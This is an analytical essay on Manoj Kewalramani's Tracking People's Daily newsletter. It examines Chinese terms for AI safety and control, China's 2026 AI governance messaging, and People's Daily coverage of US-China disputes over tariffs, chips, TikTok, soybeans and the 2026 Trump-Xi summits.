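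The Chinese language helps to link safety and security because one word, 安全 (*anquan*), means both. A translator has to choose between them. In one sentence of Miao's article, Kewalramani uses "security" in the stock phrase about balancing development and security, then "safe" in "a safe and reliable development environment". Both choices are reasonable, but in English "AI safety" suggests preventing accidents and misbehaving systems, while "security" suggests protecting the state, so someone reading only the translation could think that Miao had changed the subject.

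Similarly, subscribers who read the Chinese can see that Miao uses one word, 可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", for both risk control and self-reliance. He wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", meaning that people can govern what it does, and chips and software to be "autonomous, controllable", meaning that no foreign supplier can cut them off.

Official translators sometimes use both "safety" and "security" instead of choosing between them. The Chinese Consulate General in Chicago's (2026) account of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 refers to "safety and security" and to AI that is "safe, secure and controllable".

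At that conference, Xi made four observations on AI, beginning with openness and shared innovation, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Jamestown Foundation (2026), a Washington research institute, traces to a proposal at the previous year's conference, where China had issued a 13-point plan for governing AI.

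The People's Daily article *World AI Conference sends new signals on China's AI development* (2026) presents all this as a change in China's role, from taking part in international rule-making to supplying "public goods" for the world. Xue and Chen (2026) used the phrase in the title of an August theory-page article, *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*. Kewalramani's subscribers had already seen the phrase in March, when Miao wrote that China should shape AI into "an international public good that benefits humanity".

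The tone on risk changed more. In March, Miao had written of a growing possibility of serious security problems. On 8 July, Xi told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later, Xi's conference speech also "leaned unusually hard into the risks", according to Trivium China (2026), while still backing open-source work and wider use of the technology. Kewalramani reads People's Daily for changes in wording like this. However, no post of his on the conference has turned up, and the latest available edition dates from 18 June 2026, so it isn't clear whether he was publishing in July.

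### How much of the newsletter is about AI

AI is a minor subject in the newsletter, at least judging by its headlines. Of 19 headlines from 2024 to 2026, only the one announcing the AI+ cooperation initiative mentions AI. Others include *China-Vietnam Ink 45 Deals* and *Beijing's Employment Plan Warns Against 'Large-scale Unemployment Risks'*. The sample consists of five editions from around the Third Plenum of July 2024, four from April to August 2025, seven from 15 to 26 September 2025 and three from consecutive days in June 2026.

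This sample isn't random, because it was drawn from what was easy to find. It leaves out the Miao edition, which turned up in a search for AI and would have biased the count. The newsletter's listing cuts off three of the September headlines, and the missing text might mention AI. A broader count of technology policy would add two more, one on "Chips Friction" and one on new quality productive forces and intelligent manufacturing.

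The newsletter's headlines also understate its coverage of AI. The technology list in the plenum preview and Li Qiang's remark about "AI + service trade" both appear in posts or reports on other subjects. Some of this emphasis comes from the newspaper itself, though AI occasionally leads its front page. The China Media Project describes a Monday edition in which two matching columns under the masthead presented the leadership's vision of AI. Readers following AI through Kewalramani's newsletter would do better to search his archive for the term than to rely on the subject lines.

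## What it reports on rivalry with the United States

When Peaple asked Kewalramani in May 2022 how anti-American the People's Daily was, he described two messages. The first was that the world is in an ideological conflict centered on the United States. He added that the Chinese side wages it too, because Xi has promoted the superiority of China's system. He called the second message "a glimmer of hope". It holds that narrow-minded American politicians who want short-term gains are holding their country's China policy hostage, and that if they dropped their ideological mindset, the two countries could coexist and keep benefiting from each other.

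His clearest example of the hostile message was the war in Ukraine. In the first weeks the paper printed almost nothing about it unless Xi spoke to Vladimir Putin. From March its commentators blamed the United States, which they said had ignored Russia's interests and stoked conflict in Europe to keep its hegemony. The paper ran ten commentaries on this theme in April. Kewalramani noticed that the paper never held Moscow responsible in its coverage. It similarly called foreign criticism of the internment camps in Xinjiang a mainly American plot to contain China.

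His posts from 2024 to 2026 support both messages, though not quite as he put them in 2022. They contain a lot about American hegemony, but the dispute is mostly over tariffs, chips and sanctions, and hardly about ideology. The hope of a mutually beneficial relationship also survives, but by 2026 it had shrunk to a proposal for keeping competition within limits.

### Tariffs, electric cars and soybeans

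On 14 May 2024 the Biden administration announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. At a press conference with his Pakistani counterpart the next day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called American sanctions and tariffs "the most typical form of hegemonic bullying in the world today". He argued that the tariffs broke World Trade Organization rules and exposed America's loss of confidence, and that "certain individuals" there had become irrational in trying to preserve a unipolar world. Kewalramani quoted Xinhua's report of the remarks in his edition for 16 May, commenting only that Wang "took some shots at the US too".

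The Zhong Sheng commentary in the same edition dealt with "overcapacity", the American complaint that Chinese factories make far more electric cars, batteries and solar panels than China can use. Zhong Sheng replied that the world has too little green manufacturing, citing an International Energy Agency forecast that demand for new energy vehicles would reach 45 million in 2030, 4.5 times the 2022 figure. The commentary also argued that people who talked of overcapacity wanted an excuse for trade barriers. The forecast is a weak reply, since the Americans were complaining about exports in 2024, not demand in 2030. Kewalramani translates the commentary at length but does not point this out.

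Wang and Zhong Sheng both blamed particular Americans rather than the country. Wang spoke of "certain individuals" and Zhong Sheng of "some people", and the commentary ends with an offer to work with all parties on fair competition. This closely matches Kewalramani's description to Peaple of a quarrel with politicians that leaves room to repair the relationship.

Zhong Sheng was gentler on 2 April 2025, when Donald Trump was about to announce new global tariffs. That day's commentary emphasised the "tangible benefits" of American farm exports, which met Chinese demand and raised American farmers' incomes. The Edge Malaysia's *China touts trade benefits for US in last-ditch tariff appeal* (2025) treats it as an attempt to cool tensions. The commentary also contained a threat. According to Dim Sums' *China Warns of Threat to U.S. Farm Trade* (2025), a post on a blog about China's rural economy,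 it warned that a trade war could destroy the foundation of farm trade and blamed Washington for losses that China's own retaliatory tariffs would inflict on American farmers. Kewalramani put the threat in his headline, "Trade War will Hurt US Agriculture Exports to China".

A year later, in *New Framework for Old Frictions as Xi Meets Trump in Beijing* (15 May 2026), Kewalramani gave his own view of the farm trade. The White House had just announced that the two presidents wanted China to buy more American farm goods, but he expects little from new promises to buy. "We've been here before," he wrote. In January 2020 China promised large purchases under a trade deal with the first Trump administration, and he cites the economist Chad Bown's finding that American farm exports ended that year 18% short of the commitment. China has since become less dependent on American food, most visibly on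 soybeans. Xi warned officials in 2021 not to let anyone "seize us by the throat" over food, and Kewalramani thinks Chinese strategists now treat food supply as a matter of national security.

### TikTok, chips and containment

On one page in September 2025, the People's Daily printed both a conciliatory report on trade talks with the United States and an attack on American trade pressure. Kewalramani translates the report in *Xi's Unified Market Agenda* (2025), the Tracking People's Daily edition for 16 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met in Madrid and reached a "basic framework consensus" on TikTok, the video app that American law required its Chinese owner to sell. He Lifeng said that the economic relationship was in essence mutually beneficial and asked Washington to lift its restrictions on China. The attack came from a foreign ministry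 spokesman, who accused the United States of "unilateralism, bullying and economic coercion" for asking allies to put tariffs on Chinese goods because China buys Russian oil.

On the dispute over chips, Kewalramani quotes Reuters rather than People's Daily. Reuters reported that China's market regulator had accused Nvidia of breaking the anti-monopoly law. Five years earlier, Beijing had let Nvidia buy the Israeli company Mellanox on condition that it kept supplying China with high-tech chips. American export controls later forced Nvidia to stop selling its most advanced chips there. An analyst told Reuters that the accusation was probably a response to Washington, which had put 23 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist three days earlier.

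He also quotes Xinhua on a new investigation by the commerce ministry into American chip policy. It was to cover:

- tariffs on Chinese chips since 2018;
- limits since 2022 on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chipmaking in the United States;
- guidance from May 2025 that restricted the use of Huawei's Ascend chips and the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models.

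A ministry spokesperson described such measures as "containment and suppression" of China's high-tech industries, including advanced chips and AI.

Kewalramani introduces these reports as "worth noting in the context of the China-US talks" and adds no analysis. Including them was useful because a subscriber who saw only He Lifeng's remarks would have thought relations were warmer than they were. He could have pointed out that, in the TikTok terms, China insisted on approving the export of the app's technology, including any licence for the algorithm, even as it objected to American controls on chip exports.

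Xinhua's plenum preview, which Tracking People's Daily carried on 20 October, links containment to self-reliance most clearly. In a list of troubles that the party had overcome in five years, Xinhua said China had responded to "continuously escalating external suppression and containment" by concentrating on its own affairs and basing its development on its own strength. The sentence doesn't mention chips, but its wording matches the commerce ministry's complaint about chip controls, and Xinhua's list of technological achievements includes Chinese chips.

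The official argument is that America is trying to hold China back, so China must make its own technology. American controls strengthened the case for self-reliance, but Chinese leaders had adopted that aim before most of the controls existed. Xi made his remark about survival in January 2021, nearly two years before the broad American chip controls of October 2022, although Washington had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips.

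### Talk or fight

The passage Kewalramani marked as important in the plenum preview begins with three Chinese measures: tighter export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics; restrictions on exports of superhard materials; and special port fees on American ships. Xinhua presents all three as responses to American pressure. Washington saw the rare-earth controls as an escalation, and Trump had threatened a further 100% tariff.

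The formula 谈,大门敞开;打,奉陪到底 follows. In Kewalramani's translation, the door is wide open if you want to talk, and "if you want to fight, we will see it through to the end". Xinhua adds that unnamed observers had noticed how much calmer and more resilient China's response was.

Kewalramani doesn't explain why the passage matters. The three measures are a better reason than the formula, which Chinese state television had already used in a widely shared broadcast in May 2019, during the first trade war. China was now restricting exports that other countries needed, much as the United States had done with chips, and Xinhua put this on the front page as an achievement, in the same paragraph as the response to the pandemic and the fight against poverty.

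A week later the tone was quite different. Fortune (2025) reported a People's Daily article of 27 October that described five rounds of trade talks as proof that neither country wanted to decouple. The paper urged both sides to "meet each other halfway", and they reached a truce within days.

### The 2026 summits

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Kewalramani headlined the 13 May edition of Tracking People's Daily *Guo Jiping Article Defines Contours of the Handshake Xi is Offering Trump* (2026), treating a People's Daily commentary as an offer to Trump. (Guo Jiping is another of the paper's collective pen names, used for long essays on world affairs.) He also quotes a new treaty between China and Tajikistan, carried in the same day's paper, in which the two governments jointly oppose "unilateralism, protectionism, and economic bullying". The clause names no country, but Wang Yi and the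 foreign ministry had used much the same words about the United States.

The front page of 15 May was entirely about Trump and Xi. According to the Chinese readout, which Kewalramani quotes, Xi announced a new formulation, a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", to guide relations for the next three years and beyond. It means cooperation comes first, competition stays "within proper limits", differences are manageable and both sides can expect peace. At the banquet Xi said that China's rejuvenation and "making America great again can go hand in hand". He took a much harder line on Taiwan, warning that mishandling the issue could lead to clashes and even conflict.

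This is warmer than anything in the posts of 2024 and 2025, but Xi was not proposing to restore the old relationship. That same month the People's Daily said that relations with the United States "cannot return to the past", a phrase the consultancy SinoInsider highlighted in *Beyond the headlines of China's 'strong' April trade data* (2026).

AI became a separate subject of diplomacy after the summit. In a commentary on 1 June, the People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation while accusing "some people" in America of weaponising it through chip export controls and limits on cloud computing (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, 2026). Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) emphasises the accusation. None of Kewalramani's known posts discusses the commentary.

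The presidents met again at the White House in September (CSIS, *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits*, 2026). Washington announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After talks in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

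### Kewalramani's view of the competition

Kewalramani compared the two governments' readouts of the summit in the 15 May edition of Tracking People's Daily, under the heading "My Note", and found "two very different interpretations of the same meeting". He thought it remarkable that the American readout left out military communication, which the Chinese one mentioned. The American readout concentrated on market access, fentanyl, farm goods and Iran.

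He considers Xi's new formulation extremely important. He thinks Beijing is arguing for "managed competition" and wants a stable, predictable relationship at least until Trump leaves office. The framework also lets Beijing press Trump to restrain Congress on sensitive matters, such as an arms package for Taiwan. He traces the approach itself to the second half of the Biden administration, when the two governments spoke of "guardrails" and set up working groups on the economy, finance and export controls.

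Kewalramani doubts that the calm will last. He thinks the two sides will probably disagree "sooner rather than later" about what the framework means in practice, such as who decides the "proper limits" of competition. He points out that the November 2025 truce did not stop sanctions and countermeasures. Chips look like the obvious subject for such a disagreement. Neither readout he quotes mentions them, although representatives of Nvidia, Micron and Qualcomm were in the business delegation that met Premier Li Qiang during the visit.

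In an article quoted by Sinocism before the September summit, Ryan Hass, a former Obama administration official now at the Brookings Institution, wrote that Beijing wants stability to "buy time and space to strengthen self-reliance", and not necessarily to improve relations. Kewalramani doesn't go that far in his note, but both the note and his comments on soybeans are compatible with Hass's view.

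Kewalramani has also written about the wider balance of power, in the September 2025 essay *The Contested Birth of Multipolarity* on the newsletter's homepage. His summit edition includes a detail relevant to whether the world is moving towards several centres of power. While Trump was in Beijing, New Delhi was hosting the foreign ministers of BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that often presents itself as an alternative to American dominance. Wang Yi stayed in Beijing, and the next day's People's Daily did not cover the meeting. Kewalramani wrote that this "tells you a bit about where Beijing's priorities lie". Although one day's paper is thin evidence and any newspaper would have led with Trump, its editors chose to leave out BRICS altogether.

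### Writing for foreign readers

Foreigners also read the paper's commentary on America, so it may show how Beijing wants to bargain more than what Chinese leaders believe. Kewalramani partly concedes this. He told Peaple that "increasingly what you say at home is no longer just at home", and by using the word "handshake" in his May 2026 headline, he assumed that the paper was addressing Trump.

The dates support the objection. The commentary on farm exports appeared on the eve of Trump's tariffs. During the Madrid talks, a commentary reported in the MNI press digest for 15 September 2025 offered dialogue and promised firmness on TikTok. In October the paper went from talk of fighting to the end to talk of meeting halfway in seven days, and the leaders' opinion of America is unlikely to have changed that fast. Some of the writing is plainly meant for foreign readers. In June 2026, for example,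 People's Daily Online (2026) published an article in English accusing American institutions and technology companies of smearing China's AI industry.

Dim Sums doubted that Trump's officials would read the farm commentary, but they didn't need to, since foreign news outlets reported it within hours. The "talk or fight" passage is a better exception, because it comes from a plenum preview that Xinhua wrote for cadres. It was probably meant to reassure them at least as much as to warn Washington.

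The tone of a commentary mostly reflects the state of the negotiations, but the claim that America wants to contain China persists through both tariffs and talks. It appears in Kewalramani's account of 2022, the overcapacity commentary of 2024 and the plenum preview of 2025. This doesn't prove that China's leaders believe the claim, since they could be repeating it because it is useful.

Actions that require Chinese leaders to give something up are better evidence of their views than what the People's Daily prints. In April 2025 Zhong Sheng praised the farm trade as good for both countries, but this was a bargaining position. China had spent years reducing its reliance on American soybeans, which meant giving up some of those benefits. That shift suggests that its leaders fear depending on the United States, and Kewalramani learned of it from trade assessments, not from the People's Daily.
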